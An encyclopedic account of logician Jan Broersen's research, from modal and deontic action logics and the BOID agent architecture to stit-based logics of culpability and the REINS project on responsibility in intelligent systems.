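# Jan Broersen: from modal action logics to responsible intelligent systems

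## The Amsterdam doctorate: logics for specifying what systems do, up to 2003

Jan Broersen is a Dutch logician who works on artificial intelligence. He holds the chair of logical methods in artificial intelligence in Utrecht University's philosophy department. Utrecht University's *Prof. dr. ir. Jan Broersen* lists his background as mathematics, logic and computer science. His first research, at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam, was in software design, on how to describe what a system should do precisely enough to prove things about it.

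Broersen's doctoral work concerned reactive systems, such as operating systems and the controls of a railway crossing, which keep responding to their environment. Unlike a program that sorts a list and stops, they have no final answer to check. Several things often happen in them at once, and programmers lose sight of what their decisions lead to. Broersen's tools for dealing with this were all varieties of modal logic.

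### Modal, dynamic and deontic logic

Modal logic extends ordinary logic with operators for what holds in all, or in some, of a set of alternative states. The meaning of the operators depends on what the states are. They express necessity and possibility when the states are ways the world could have been, and time when the states are later moments. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* also lists knowledge, belief, obligation and action among the things they can express.

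In dynamic logic the alternatives are the states to which an action can lead. If the states of a system are drawn as dots, each action is a set of arrows between them. Then [a]p is true in a state if p is true at the end of every a-arrow that leaves it, that is, after every way of performing a. ⟨a⟩p is true if p holds after at least one way of performing a. For a coin toss, ⟨toss⟩heads is true and [toss]heads is false. If no a-arrow leaves a state, [a]p is true there for any p, even a contradiction, so logicians can express "a cannot happen" by putting a contradiction in place of p. Actions also combine: "a;b" is a followed by b, "a ∪ b" is a choice between them, and "a*" is a repeated zero or more times.

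Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, developed in moral philosophy but is also used to specify software. Wieringa and Meyer (1993), in *Actors, actions, and initiative in normative system specification*, gave the example of a library. A member who borrows a book must return it within 21 days, and if that doesn't happen the library must send a reminder. A designer can build the system so that it always sends the reminder, but can't ensure that the member returns the book. The specification therefore has to state what ought to happen, allow that it may not, and state what follows if it doesn't.

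### The railway crossing

Roel Wieringa, who co-wrote the library example, also wrote an early paper with Broersen about systems made of many communicating parts. Engineers usually draw such systems as diagrams, which don't come with a method of proof. Temporal logic, the modal logic of time, has one but handles named actions poorly. Dynamic logic handles named actions well but was designed for one action at a time. In *A Logic for the Specification of Multi-Object Systems*, Broersen and Wieringa (1999) extended dynamic logic to simultaneous actions and called the result Multi-Object Dynamic Logic (MODL).

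The main idea is to label each arrow with a set of actions that all happen in that one step. An arrow labelled {a, b} counts as a way of doing a, a way of doing b and a way of doing both. This satisfies two of the paper's requirements. First, effects accumulate, so whatever holds after every a-step also holds after every step that combines a with b. Second, a combined step may have effects that neither action has alone. The second requirement matters most for stating that two actions cannot happen together. For example, to say that a gate cannot open and close at once, one writes that the joint step leads to a contradiction. In David Peleg's earlier Concurrent Dynamic Logic, one can always trace the effect of a compound process to one of its parts, so one could infer from this statement that opening alone, or closing alone, is impossible, which makes the logic useless for specification.

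MODL also has a negation for steps, where "not a" covers every step whose label lacks a. A designer can use it to state that only a can make p true, without listing all the actions that leave p unchanged. The designer can also state that no step contains a without b, which is how the paper represents one component triggering another. For example, if the power is on, pressing the button implies that the light comes on in the same step.

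The worked example, taken from an article by A.C. Shaw, has five components: a sensor at each end of a stretch of track, a gate between them, a monitor that counts the trains on the stretch, and a gate controller. Broersen and Wieringa translated the five diagrams into more than 35 axioms, which a single model satisfies. In that model, one arrow represents the whole chain of events when the first train arrives: the train passes the sensor, the count goes to one and the gate closes. Broersen and Wieringa then stated a safety property (if the gate is open, the count is zero) and a liveness property (if the stretch will eventually be empty, a closed gate will eventually open).

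The demonstration is neat but has two limits. First, the safety property holds partly because triggering takes no time in the model, whereas a real gate takes some seconds to come down. Second, MODL cannot express the liveness property, so an engineer would need another logic for that half of the example. Broersen and Wieringa used a temporal logic called CTL. They report that MODL has no equivalent for CTL's "on every path, p until q", and "on every path, eventually q" depends on that operator.

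### The thesis

Broersen's doctoral thesis, *Modal Action Logics for Reasoning about Reactive Systems* (2003), included this work and much more. He defended it on 25 February 2003. BNVKI Newsletter's *Into the Depths of Space by Self-Replication* (2003), an issue of the Belgian-Dutch AI association's periodical, lists his supervisors as John-Jules Meyer, Wieringa and R.P. van de Riet. The logician Barteld Kooi reviewed the thesis that summer in another issue, *AI on and off the Road* (2003), and described four main parts: how actions combine, how to add time to a logic of action, how to single out the intended models of a specification, and how to add norms.

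The part on intended models concerns what a specification leaves out. A designer writes that returning a book makes it available, but not that the other books stay where they are, so the axioms, read strictly, allow a model in which the other books vanish. This is the frame problem. Two related problems are that nobody can list every circumstance in which an action would fail (the qualification problem) and that actions have indirect effects (the ramification problem). *Preferential semantics for action specification in first-order modal action logic*, a separate paper by Broersen and Wieringa, deals with the missing assumptions by ranking models so that the intended ones rank highest and the designer need not write the assumptions down.

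In the thesis, Broersen holds that the choice of logic depends on the task. Verifying a finished system requires a logic that can handle all its details, while designing one allows more abstraction. He divides design into specifying the system and specifying the requirements on it. Norms belong in the requirements, since it is natural to write that a system must do one thing and may not do another. Kooi was surprised to find deontic logic applied to algorithms at all, and devoted most of the review to this part.

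### Norms as a branch of dynamic logic

The starting point was a proposal that Meyer had made in 1988 in *A different approach to deontic logic*. The philosopher Alan Ross Anderson had earlier suggested reducing obligation to ordinary modal logic with the help of one special statement, V, for "a violation has occurred". Meyer moved the idea to actions. As Meyer, in *Deontic Dynamic Logic* (2019), restates it, the definitions are:

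- a is forbidden if [a]V: every way of doing a leads to a violation.
- a is permitted if it is not forbidden, so at least one way of doing a leads to no violation.
- a is obligatory if [not-a]V: every way of not doing a leads to a violation.

Take a borrower whose book is due today and who can do three things.

| Action | Resulting state | V? |
|---|---|---|
| return | book back on the shelf | no |
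| renew | loan extended | no |
| keep | book overdue | yes |

Keeping the book is forbidden, since [keep]V holds. Returning it is permitted but not obligatory, because not returning it includes renewing it, which leads to no violation. "Return or renew" is obligatory, because the only other option is to keep the book, and that always ends in V. Now suppose another reader has reserved the book and the library blocks renewals. The renew row disappears, and keeping is the only way of not returning, so returning becomes obligatory.

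So far "not-a" has meant "one of the other rows". The definition of negation has to include that restriction, and the standard one in dynamic logic doesn't. In dynamic logic an action is a set of pairs of states, before and after, and its negation is every other pair of states in the model, whether or not any action connects them. Suppose we add to the library model a state in which the library never bought the book. Nothing the borrower does today leads to that state, but under the standard definition "not (return or renew)" does. V is false there, so the obligation no longer holds. The obligation fails even without the extra state, because the negation also includes the pair that runs from the present state back to itself, and V is false there too. An obligation could then hold only where V was already true, or where the obligatory action could itself lead back to the present state.

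In *Stratified action negation, a logic about travel*, Sun and Dong recount Broersen's explanation of the problem with the standard definition of action negation. Under that definition, "a or not-a" reaches every state, but a person can't reach every state just by either writing a paper or not writing one.

Broersen's remedy was to make negation relative. He presented it in *Relativized Action Negation for Dynamic Logics* (2003) and again in *Action negation and alternative reductions for dynamic deontic logics* (2004), which outlines the main ideas of the thesis. Not-a is everything that the available elementary actions can bring about, in any combination the language permits, except a. In the library example, removing return and renew from the three rows leaves keep, and the borrower is under an obligation again. MODL's negation already worked this way for single steps, since it ranged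 only over steps present in the model. The new definition also covers sequences and repetitions.

Relative negation depends on the designer's vocabulary. If the library adds a fourth action, replacing the book with a new copy, and treats it as no violation, then "return or renew" is no longer obligatory, which seems right. The result is less welcome if the language contains repetition. Zero repetitions then count as an action, so staying in the present state becomes a way of not returning the book, and under Meyer's reduction the obligation again disappears. However, the negation and the reduction are separate layers, so a designer can keep the negation and change the reduction.

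Meyer's original system used a more complicated negation, to meet two requirements that a relation between states can't fully meet. Meyer wanted not-a to include a different action that happens to have the same effect as a. If handing a book in at the desk and dropping it in the box lead to exactly the same state, Broersen's definition treats them as one action, so "not handing it in at the desk" excludes dropping it in the box. Meyer also wanted the negation of a sequence to cover failure at any step, so that not doing "return, then pay" means either not returning, or returning and then not paying. To meet both requirements, the system used infinite sequences of steps and a rule for which part of each sequence counts. As a result, it lost a basic law of dynamic logic, that p holds after "a or b" exactly when it holds after a and after b, which was no longer true in general.

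Sun and Dong accept Broersen's criticism of the standard definition but object to his replacement. Under both definitions, "a or not-a" is the same action whatever a is, so permitting Hamlet to be or not to be is the same as permitting James Bond to kill or not to kill. They propose instead that, from each state where a is possible, not-a leads to all the states to which a does not lead. This separates the two permissions only if living and killing are possible in different states. It also readmits the states that no action can reach, the fault Broersen set out to repair. His version seems better suited to specifying systems, but the question stayed open. In *To Do Something Else*, Ju and van Eijck later built two deontic logics that differ in how they formalise refraining from an action.

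### Choices and sequences

Meyer's definition of permission has a well-known awkward consequence. If buying chewing gum is permitted, so is "buying chewing gum or killing the queen", because one way of doing it is harmless. Wieringa and Meyer had blocked this by recording who makes the choice. Broersen asked who makes the choice in software, where a designer who writes "a or b" into the requirements lets the system pick either. Permission for "a or b" should therefore include permission for a, and if a is forbidden, "a or b" should be forbidden too. One way to get this is to call an action permitted only when every way of doing it avoids a violation. "Return or keep" is permitted under Meyer's definition because the borrower might return the book, but forbidden under Broersen's requirements because the borrower might keep it.

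A borrower who keeps a book too long, then returns it and pays the fine, may end with a clean record. Whether the whole sequence was permitted depends on the type of norm. Broersen distinguished goal norms, which apply only to the state an action ends in, from process norms, which also apply to what happens on the way. If a process norm permits a sequence, it permits every part of it. Kooi illustrated the difference with the holy hand grenade in *Monty Python and the Holy Grail*, whose user must count to three and is forbidden to stop at two or go on to four. Those instructions are consistent only as goal norms. Kooi credited Broersen with being the first to draw the distinction, but Ron van der Meyden had already raised the underlying problem. He objected that Meyer's system permits killing the president and then opening a door, provided that opening the door is permitted afterwards, and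 he built a logic in which permission depends on the whole path.

Broersen had not applied any of this to a real system. He remarked at the end of the thesis that it lacked a case study, and Kooi regretted this too. The deontic part rests on small examples and on intuitions about which inferences should hold. This is normal in the field, but it leaves open whether an engineer would benefit from that part of the work.

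After his doctorate, Broersen stayed at the Vrije Universiteit as a postdoctoral researcher in Frank van Harmelen's knowledge representation and reasoning group. According to Utrecht University's *Project members*, he then moved to Utrecht as an assistant professor in the Intelligent Systems group, which Meyer headed.

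## Agents and agency in Utrecht's computer science department, 2001 to 2013

Broersen joined Meyer's group in Utrecht between February 2003, when he defended his thesis, and 2005, when a journal article gave Utrecht as his address. The thesis is about systems whose behaviour a designer specifies in advance, but in 2001, before the move, he had also begun to work on agents, which are programs that must decide for themselves what to do. A few years later he began to work on logics for stating who brought something about.

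Broersen developed the agent model BOID with two colleagues from Amsterdam, Leendert van der Torre and Mehdi Dastani. By 2005 Dastani was in Utrecht too, and van der Torre was at the research institute CWI in Amsterdam and at Delft. Broersen worked on the logic of agency with Andreas Herzig and Nicolas Troquard, who were based in Toulouse. He also wrote with Meyer, and Utrecht University's list of his publications includes their joint papers from 2008 on, about coalitions of agents and how to forbid undesirable agreements between them.

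### BOID: which desires and duties to follow

BOID adds obligations (the O) to BDI, an older family of agent models in which beliefs, desires and intentions determine what a program does. Programmers usually build norms into a system so that it can't break them. *The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) treats obligations as one more input, since an autonomous agent may have a desire or an earlier plan that outweighs a norm. The agent can't act on all its inputs, and its main problem is choosing which desires and obligations to follow.

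Each of the four components is a set of defeasible rules of the form "if a, then w". The program combines them as follows:

1. Start with the agent's observations, which no rule can override.
2. Find every rule whose condition is in the set so far and whose conclusion doesn't contradict that set.
3. Apply the one that ranks highest, add its conclusion to the set, and return to step 2.
4. Stop when no rule adds anything new.

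The result is called an extension. A planning component then looks for actions that would achieve what is in it.

In the basic model, all the rules of one component rank above all the rules of the next, so the order of the four letters determines the type of agent. For example, an agent may believe that it can't get time off work, believe that without time off there will be no vacation, and desire a vacation. If beliefs rank first, both belief rules fire and together they block the desire. If the desire ranks first, "vacation" goes into the set first and the second belief rule can no longer fire. The agent ends up with a vacation and no time off, which is wishful thinking. Broersen and his colleagues call an agent realistic if its beliefs rank first, as they do in six of the 24 possible orders. A realistic agent is social if its obligations rank above its desires, and selfish if the reverse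 holds. It is stable if its intentions rank above both, so that it sticks to earlier plans.

The paper illustrates social and selfish agents with a trip to a conference. The agent intends to go. It is obliged not to spend too much if it goes, and it desires a good hotel. It also believes that the secretary has already booked an expensive ticket, and that with an expensive ticket it can keep costs down only by taking a cheap hotel.

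| Step | Social agent (B, I, O, D) | Selfish agent (B, I, D, O) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Belief: the ticket is expensive | Belief: the ticket is expensive |
| 2 | Intention: go to the conference | Intention: go to the conference |
| 3 | Obligation: don't spend too much | Desire: a good hotel |
| 4 | Belief: so the hotel is cheap | Belief: so the trip costs too much |
| 5 | The desire for a good hotel can't fire | The obligation can't fire |

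The printed program for this example mistakenly swaps the two hotels and omits the belief that an expensive ticket and a good hotel together cost too much, which the table adds at step 4. Without that belief, nothing blocks the obligation, so the selfish agent would adopt both the good hotel and the goal of not overspending.

The program returns to the agent's beliefs after every step because a choice can have consequences that bear on whether to make it. Broersen and colleagues borrow an example in which Al owes one task to Bob and another to Chris and can't do both. If Al decides against Bob's task, he must also tell Bob. This further duty matters to the decision because failing to tell Bob would make Al look unreliable, even if the task itself is trivial, but it only arises once Al has decided. The program therefore has to work each option out to the end before it picks one.

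When the ranking leaves a tie, the full version of BOID produces several extensions and an extra component selects one. The paper lists six ways of selecting, including random choice, and states that all have drawbacks. So the model works well when the ranking settles the matter but offers little help otherwise. The ranking is also crude, because a social agent gives up any desire, however strong, for any conflicting obligation, however small.

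In *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture*, Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre (2005) looked for a definition of realism that doesn't depend on a ranking. Roughly, a desire is realistic if every belief rule that fires without it still fires when it is put back. In the vacation case, both belief rules fire without the desire, but only one fires for the wishful thinker. This test works for any program that turns rules into extensions.

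In the 2005 paper, a belief component may repeat what the agent has observed, but a desire component shouldn't repeat what the agent believes. For example, someone who desires to go to the dentist and believes that it will hurt does not desire the pain.

Time is a harder problem, because BOID's rules don't include times. An agent that believes the fence is white now and desires it to be green later isn't engaged in wishful thinking, since it can paint the fence. Broersen and colleagues set such cases aside, which is a large exception because most goals conflict with how things are at present. There was a prototype in the programming language Prolog, but the evidence for BOID in these papers consists of small examples, as it did for the deontic part of the thesis.

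### From named actions to "seeing to it that"

In dynamic logic, [a]p means that p would hold if someone did a, but not that anyone does a. To hold an agent responsible for an accident, we must be able to state that the agent did something and that the accident resulted from it. In *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of Mens Rea*, Broersen (2010) writes that the main virtue of stit logic is that it can express that an agent actually makes a choice, which most other logics cannot.

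Nuel Belnap and other philosophers of action developed stit logic around 1990. It describes what agents ensure by acting, without naming the actions themselves. Its models are trees of moments that branch towards the future. A history is a complete path through the tree, representing one way everything might go. At each moment, an agent's choices divide the histories that are still possible into groups, and making a choice rules out all the groups but one. Agent a sees to it that p, written [a stit]p, if p is true on every history in the chosen group. If p is true on every history through the moment, whatever anyone chooses, then p is settled, written □p.

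Suppose Anna works the gate at a railway crossing and Ben controls the train. Both choose at the same moment.

| | Ben sends the train | Ben holds the train |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna lowers the gate** | safe | safe |
| **Anna leaves the gate up** | dangerous | safe |

If Anna lowers the gate, she sees to it that the crossing is safe, because it is safe whatever Ben does. If she leaves the gate up and Ben holds the train, the crossing is also safe, but only Ben has seen to it. If she leaves it up and Ben sends the train, the crossing is dangerous. Neither of them alone has seen to that, since each choice was compatible with a safe outcome, but they have seen to it as a group. In all four combinations of their choices, Anna could have seen to it that the crossing was safe.

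The table assumes that every combination of choices is possible, so no agent can deprive another of an option at the same moment. Philosophers disagree about this condition, called the independence of agents. Belnap thought a violation would be as exotic as the strangest findings of quantum mechanics, while Brian Chellas doubted that the condition is correct. Engineers deliberately violate it when they build a safety interlock that stops Ben from sending the train while the gate is up. The interlock removes one of the table's four cells, and a stit model can represent it only by putting Anna's choice a step earlier.

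Computer scientists had their own logics for groups of agents. One of these, alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), can express that a group has a strategy to ensure something whatever the others do. In *Embedding Alternating-time Temporal Logic in Strategic STIT Logic of Agency*, Broersen, Herzig and Troquard (2006) proved that ATL translates correctly into a strategic form of stit logic, so a theory made for the philosophy of action can express everything that ATL can. In their models, time moves in discrete steps, and the choices of all agents together determine the next moment. Broersen, Herzig and Troquard (2006) had already done the same for a simpler system, Coalition Logic. In *CTL.STIT* (2010), Broersen used stit to state properties that one might want to verify in a multi-agent system.

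Without names for actions, two quite different ways of ensuring the same thing look alike. Broersen nevertheless continued to work without them. John Horty and Eric Pacuit put forward puzzles about what an agent ought to do given what it knows. *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*, by Broersen and Ramírez Abarca, later offered solutions that need no types of action.

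### Grades of guilt

Criminal law generally requires both a guilty act and a guilty mind, or mens rea. Broersen's 2011 paper on the subject in the *Journal of Applied Logic* starts from five grades of culpability in American law. From most to least culpable, a person can act purposefully, knowingly, recklessly or negligently, or be strictly liable regardless of state of mind. He proposes that each grade corresponds to a type of obligation, which is stronger when the law accepts fewer excuses.

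To define the grades he needed knowledge as well as action. Herzig and Troquard had been the first to add knowledge to stit logic, in order to capture knowing how to do something. Broersen wanted to capture knowingly doing it, and wrote it as

Kₐ[a xstit]p

where Kₐ stands for "a knows that" and the x indicates that the effect comes in the next state. The formula is true if a's choice guarantees p in every situation that a cannot tell apart from the actual one. A situation here is a state together with a history, so it includes what the agent is doing. Logicians had usually defined uncertainty over states alone, and then an agent can know things about the world but not about its own present action. An agent also does a great deal unknowingly. Someone who sends an email knowingly sends it, and by sending it causes many things that they are unaware of.

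For guilt, Broersen reused the violation statement V from deontic dynamic logic, which Paul Bartha had already brought into stit logic. Agent a is obliged to see to it that p if any choice that fails to guarantee p brings about a violation:

□(¬[a xstit]p → [a xstit]V)

Nothing in this formula concerns a's mind, so it expresses strict liability. The other grades differ only in the condition before the arrow.

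| Grade | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | ¬[a xstit]p | a does not guarantee p |
| Recklessly | ¬Kₐ[a xstit]p | a does not knowingly guarantee p |
| Knowingly recklessly | Kₐ¬[a xstit]p | a knows that its choice does not guarantee p |
| Knowingly | Kₐ[a xstit]¬p | a knowingly guarantees the opposite of p |

When Broersen wrote out the possible formulas, he found "knowingly recklessly", which is not one of the five legal grades. He takes this as a sign that the law's classification could be finer. Negligence has no formula of its own, and Broersen groups it with strict liability because in both cases it doesn't matter what the agent actually knew. The remaining difference between them is a debate about what a reasonable person would have foreseen.

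Suppose Anna must see to it that the crossing is safe, and she lowers the gate by pressing a button. The table lists the obligations she violates.

| What Anna does | Strict liability | Recklessly | Knowingly recklessly | Knowingly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presses the button, knowing that it works | no | no | no | no |
| Presses it, unsure that it works; the gate comes down | no | yes | no | no |
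| Presses it, unsure that it works; the gate stays up | yes | yes | no | no |
| Leaves the gate up, not knowing what Ben will do | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Leaves the gate up, knowing that the train can no longer stop | yes | yes | yes | yes |

If Anna leaves the gate up and Ben happens to hold the train, she still violates the strict obligation. Broersen intends this, since agents shouldn't escape an obligation because somebody else did the work for them.

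The case in which the gate comes down although Anna was unsure that it would is more awkward. She has violated the "reckless" obligation but not the strict one, even though strict liability is supposed to be the grade with the fewest excuses. Anyone who knowingly guarantees p also guarantees p, so the reckless obligation is always at least as hard to meet as the strict one. Broersen notes that the reckless obligation implies the strict one and considers this desirable, but it doesn't fit his opening claim that strict liability is the strongest grade. In words, he describes recklessness as doing something that one knows does not exclude an unlawful outcome, which is what his formula for "knowingly recklessly" expresses. If that formula stands for recklessness, the order matches the legal one, with strict liability the strongest, then recklessness, then knowledge.

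### Excuses and limits

A guilty act also has to be voluntary. If a man is thrown off a building and survives by landing on a passer-by, who dies, he has not committed a guilty act, because he had no alternative. Broersen's second example is a train passenger who sits next to someone and infects them with a fatal disease he doesn't know he carries. The passenger could have sat elsewhere, but in Broersen's view he did not infect anyone voluntarily. So for an act to be voluntary, the agent must knowingly bring about the result and must know, or at least consider it possible, that the result wasn't going to happen anyway. If this requirement were part of every obligation, nobody could be strictly liable for something they did unknowingly. Broersen avoids this conflict, but doesn't resolve it, by leaving the requirement out of his definitions of obligation.

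In the formulas above, ignorance of the law is no excuse, because a violation follows whether or not the agent knows that it is one. Putting Kₐ in front of [a xstit]V makes ignorance an excuse, because the obligation then applies only if the agent would knowingly bring about a violation.

The paper leaves out the most serious grade, acting purposefully, because its logic has no goals or intentions. BOID had both, but Broersen did not connect it to this logic. *A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2022) later added intentions. In the earlier paper's logic, knowledge and obligation also apply only to single agents, and V does not record whose violation it is. When Anna leaves the gate up and Ben sends the train, the logic can express that they created the danger together, but it has no account of their joint guilt.

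Broersen acknowledges that some of the optional principles he discusses are idealisations. Agents remember what they knowingly did, and they can't know what others are choosing at the same moment. Knowledge in this logic is also all or nothing. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the button fails, Anna can't knowingly make the crossing safe, whereas a court would want to know how large the risk was. In the same year Broersen published a paper on attempts and failed actions in a probabilistic stit logic. He and Meyer returned to failure in *Action, Failure and Free Will Choice in Stit Logic* (2014), where they argued that one can distinguish choosing, acting and failing only by taking the agent's own point of view into account.

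In XSTIT, Broersen's basic logic of action, actions take effect in the next state and not at once. This makes it possible for an algorithm to decide whether any given formula is valid, which no algorithm can do for the standard version of stit logic with several agents. In Broersen's 2009 version of the mens rea paper, "next" meant whatever all the agents jointly bring about. He later realised that this makes anything true in the next state already settled there, so the future is no longer open after one step. The 2010 version corrects this. It also leaves open whether XSTIT contains Coalition Logic, although the 2009 version claimed to prove that it does.

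### Obligations with deadlines

XSTIT covers only one step ahead, but many duties run until a deadline. Broersen had been working on deadlines since at least 2004, when he published a paper on the logic of being motivated to achieve something before a given point. In *"What I Fail to Do Today, I Have to Do Tomorrow"* (2007), he and Julien Brunel studied how obligations carry over in time.

Logicians still combine stit, obligation and time. In *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, Rong and Ding (2025) discuss duties such as a borrower's duty to pay interest every year until the loan is repaid, and they prove that their logic is complete and decidable. They answer a technical question posed by Roberto Ciuni and Emiliano Lorini, so their paper is better evidence that the approach is in use than that Broersen's own deadline logics are. They apply their logic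 to the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's concept of a power, the ability to change who owes what to whom. Someone who has been offered a phone for sale has such a power, because accepting the offer obliges them to pay and the seller to hand over the phone.

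## REINS and the move to philosophy, 2014 to 2024

Broersen's logic of guilt was about people, but in 2014 he began a project, Responsible Intelligent Systems (REINS), on who is responsible when people act through machines. The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research for the EU, paid for it with Consolidator Grant 616512. Utrecht University dates the project from 1 March 2014 to 1 March 2019. An online listing of the grant, *REINS*, gives the cost as 1,968,057 euros, all paid by the EU.

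### The planned responsibility checker

People delegate more and more decisions to devices such as pacemakers, trading programs and self-driving cars. On the project's first website, Utrecht University said that only human operators and designers can ultimately be responsible for what such devices do. These operators and designers risk losing track of what they are liable for.

Broersen proposed to extend model checking, in which an algorithm tests whether a formal model of a system satisfies a stated property. With a model checker, an engineer can find out whether a railway gate is ever open while a train passes. With a responsibility checker, the engineer could also find out who would be to blame. In the proposal, which CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, has published, the checker has three inputs: a model of the intelligent system, a model of its environment and a model of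 the norms that apply, such as a body of law. Its outputs are answers to precise questions about responsibility, liability and risk. Broersen divided the work into three research questions:

1. Which formal languages can express who is responsible when agents act alone, interact or act jointly?
2. How can we reason about grades of responsibility and risk relative to a set of norms?
3. How can a computer check responsibilities in complex systems that interact with people?

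The first two questions address gaps in the mens rea paper, which had no account of joint guilt and treated knowledge as all or nothing. Utrecht University's advertisement for the project's first jobs, *Two PhD and two postdoc positions in logic for AI*, makes the stronger claim that responsibility typically arises only where uncertainty and risk play a central role. For the third question, Broersen wanted to translate the new languages into related logics that already had fast model checkers, rather than write a checker from scratch. He and his Toulouse colleagues had translated one such logic, ATL, into stit logic in 2006, but his plan required a translation in the other direction.

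Broersen hired mostly logicians and philosophers. According to Utrecht University, Allard Tamminga worked on philosophical logic and Niels van Miltenburg on free will and the theory of action. Hein Duijf wrote a doctoral thesis on collective responsibility, and Estelle Doriot began one on grades of responsibility. Aldo Ramírez Abarca joined in 2016 to develop logics of responsibility for use in working AI systems. Sander Beckers, a computer scientist, joined in 2018 after researching actual causation, the problem of deciding which event caused a particular outcome. Utrecht University also lists a December 2016 talk by Broersen on the formal semantics of backward-looking responsibility, subtitled "who downed MH17?", a reference to the airliner shot down over Ukraine in 2014.

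### Three categories of responsibility

The project's clearest result is a classification of responsibility that Broersen derived from his analysis of mens rea and that Duijf and Ramírez Abarca developed further. Ramírez Abarca (2023) gives it in full in *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility*. An agent is causally responsible for an outcome if it brought the outcome about, informationally responsible if it did so knowingly, and motivationally responsible if it did so knowingly and intentionally. Each category has an active form for contributions and a passive form for omissions.

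| Category | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | a sees to it that p | p happens and a does not prevent it |
| Informational | a knowingly sees to it that p | p happens and a knows that it is not preventing p |
| Motivational | a knowingly and intentionally sees to it that p | p happens, and a knows that it is not preventing p and intends not to |

In every case a must also have been able to prevent p, and in the last two rows a must have been able to prevent it knowingly. The formula for active informational responsibility, for example, is

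Kₐ[a stit]p ∧ ◇Kₐ[a stit]¬p

where ◇ means that something is true on at least one history through the moment.

Suppose Carla starts a warehouse robot and it runs into David, who is repairing a shelf in its path. Nobody else could have stopped the robot, which counts only as part of the environment, and David would have been unharmed if Carla had waited. If Carla didn't know anyone was there, her responsibility is only causal. If she knew about David, it is also informational, and if she meant to hit him as well, it is also motivational.

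If a supervisor, Emma, could have cut the robot's power at the moment Carla started it but didn't, Carla's choice no longer guarantees the injury. By the definitions, Carla is therefore not actively responsible, even if she wanted to hurt David. Both women are passively responsible, since either could have prevented the injury. It is odd that an unused emergency switch should change what Carla did. Expressing that the two women caused the injury together requires a theory of group responsibility, which Ramírez Abarca leaves to future work.

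The distinction between knowledge and intention is also a problem for the logic. Suppose Carla knows that David is there and starts the robot only because she is behind schedule. Most people would say that she knowingly injured him but did not intend to. However, two of the logic's axioms together imply that if Carla intends to start the robot, and knows that starting it is bound to injure David, then she intends to injure him. So the logic treats a foreseen side effect as a purpose, although the verbal definitions distinguish them.

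The requirement that the agent could have knowingly prevented the outcome is generous to wrongdoers, and Ramírez Abarca calls it a policy of leniency. Suppose the robot is already moving towards David and one of two buttons would stop it, but Carla doesn't know which. If she does nothing, she knowingly lets the robot hit him, but she is only causally responsible because she had no option that she knew would save him.

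How much blame Carla deserves depends on what she ought to have done. Ramírez Abarca assigns a value to every history and distinguishes the choice that was in fact best from the choice that was best given what the agent knew. If Carla saw David, waiting was best in both senses, and failing to wait puts her at the highest of four levels of blame. If she had no idea he was there, waiting was best only in fact, and failing to wait puts her at the third-highest level. The second-highest level is for agents who ignored the choice their information favoured, although that choice was not in fact required. Ramírez Abarca therefore gives more weight to what agents had reason to do than to the actual facts.

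The paper's logic has no probabilities, but the team did not abandon the question of risk. The paper cites *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, a 2021 paper by Ramírez Abarca and Broersen. The full logic of responsibility would still need more work before it could be used in a checker. Ramírez Abarca proved that its axioms are sound, meaning that everything they prove is valid, but not that they prove everything valid. A complete system was possible only after removing an axiom that stops an agent's two kinds of obligation from contradicting each other. The paper leaves open whether an algorithm can decide which formulas are valid, how much computing that would take and how to implement the logic.

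### What the project finished

The team's final report, CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, describes several formalisms based on stit logic that can represent responsibility, but notes that the "programming part had to be left to future work". So the team made progress on the first two questions but little on the third. Broersen had promised only the blueprints of a prototype, but these were supposed to include the translations needed to use existing model checkers.

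Shortly before the grant ended, Broersen (2018) wrote in *Call for Participation Symposium on Responsible Intelligent Systems, Utrecht 11-13 February 2019* that the project had started with techniques for checking responsibility and had moved towards understanding the concepts involved. This was a reasonable change, because the case of Carla and Emma shows how easily a plausible definition gives a strange answer. A program that applied such a definition automatically would produce strange answers faster without correcting them.

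A more serious problem is the limited range of machines a checker could handle. According to the final report, one has to examine how a system forms its intentions and then trace a bad outcome back to the people who designed that mechanism. The team acknowledged that this presupposes a symbolic approach, in which programmers write a system's goals and rules in a form that people can read. Nobody writes these down in a neural network, and most AI systems to which people delegate decisions now run on neural networks. In the call for the symposium, Broersen defended symbolic methods, arguing that responsibility is "too abstract and precarious a notion" to be learned from data. He may be right about the concept, but his argument doesn't show how a checker could examine a system trained on data. Utrecht University's *Closing conference REINS project* (2018) shows that the team had become interested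 in combining symbolic methods with learning from data.

### Moral rules learned from feedback

Utrecht University's *About*, a later description of REINS, adds to responsibility checking the aim of giving machines enough deontic reasoning to operate under moral and legal norms. To this end, the final report proposes giving a machine defeasible moral rules, each with a weight that the machine would adjust in response to moral feedback from the people around it.

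A hospital robot might have two rules: if someone is in the way, wait; if the delivery is urgent, don't wait. At first the waiting rule has the greater weight, so the robot stands behind two chatting nurses while carrying blood to an operating theatre, and the staff complain. After enough complaints, the urgency rule outweighs the waiting rule, and the robot asks the nurses to move and drives on. But the urgency rule now also takes priority when a fallen patient is in the way. No pair of weights gives the right answer in both cases, so the robot needs a new rule for people who can't move.

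The team saw that the rules themselves would have to change, and suggested inductive logic programming, a method from the 1990s that learns from positive and negative examples by making existing rules more general or more specific. The proposal is only a sketch in the report. The team didn't settle how far one complaint should shift a weight, or whose complaints should count, which matters because a robot that learns from anyone nearby can learn bad manners as well as good ones.

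Lisa Dargasz, a master's student at Saarland University, has since built something similar. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz 2025) starts from a software agent that learns by trial and error to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People may be standing on the bridge or drowning in the river below. Dargasz adds a reasoning unit with default rules that link facts to obligations, such as "someone is in the water, so rescue them", and a ranking for cases in which the agent can't meet every obligation. If the agent ignores a drowning person, it receives feedback from a "moral judge" that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and it adds the missing rule. It learns the ranking the same way. Separate components then make the agent's behaviour conform to its obligations. For example, a shield can block any move that would push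 someone off the bridge.
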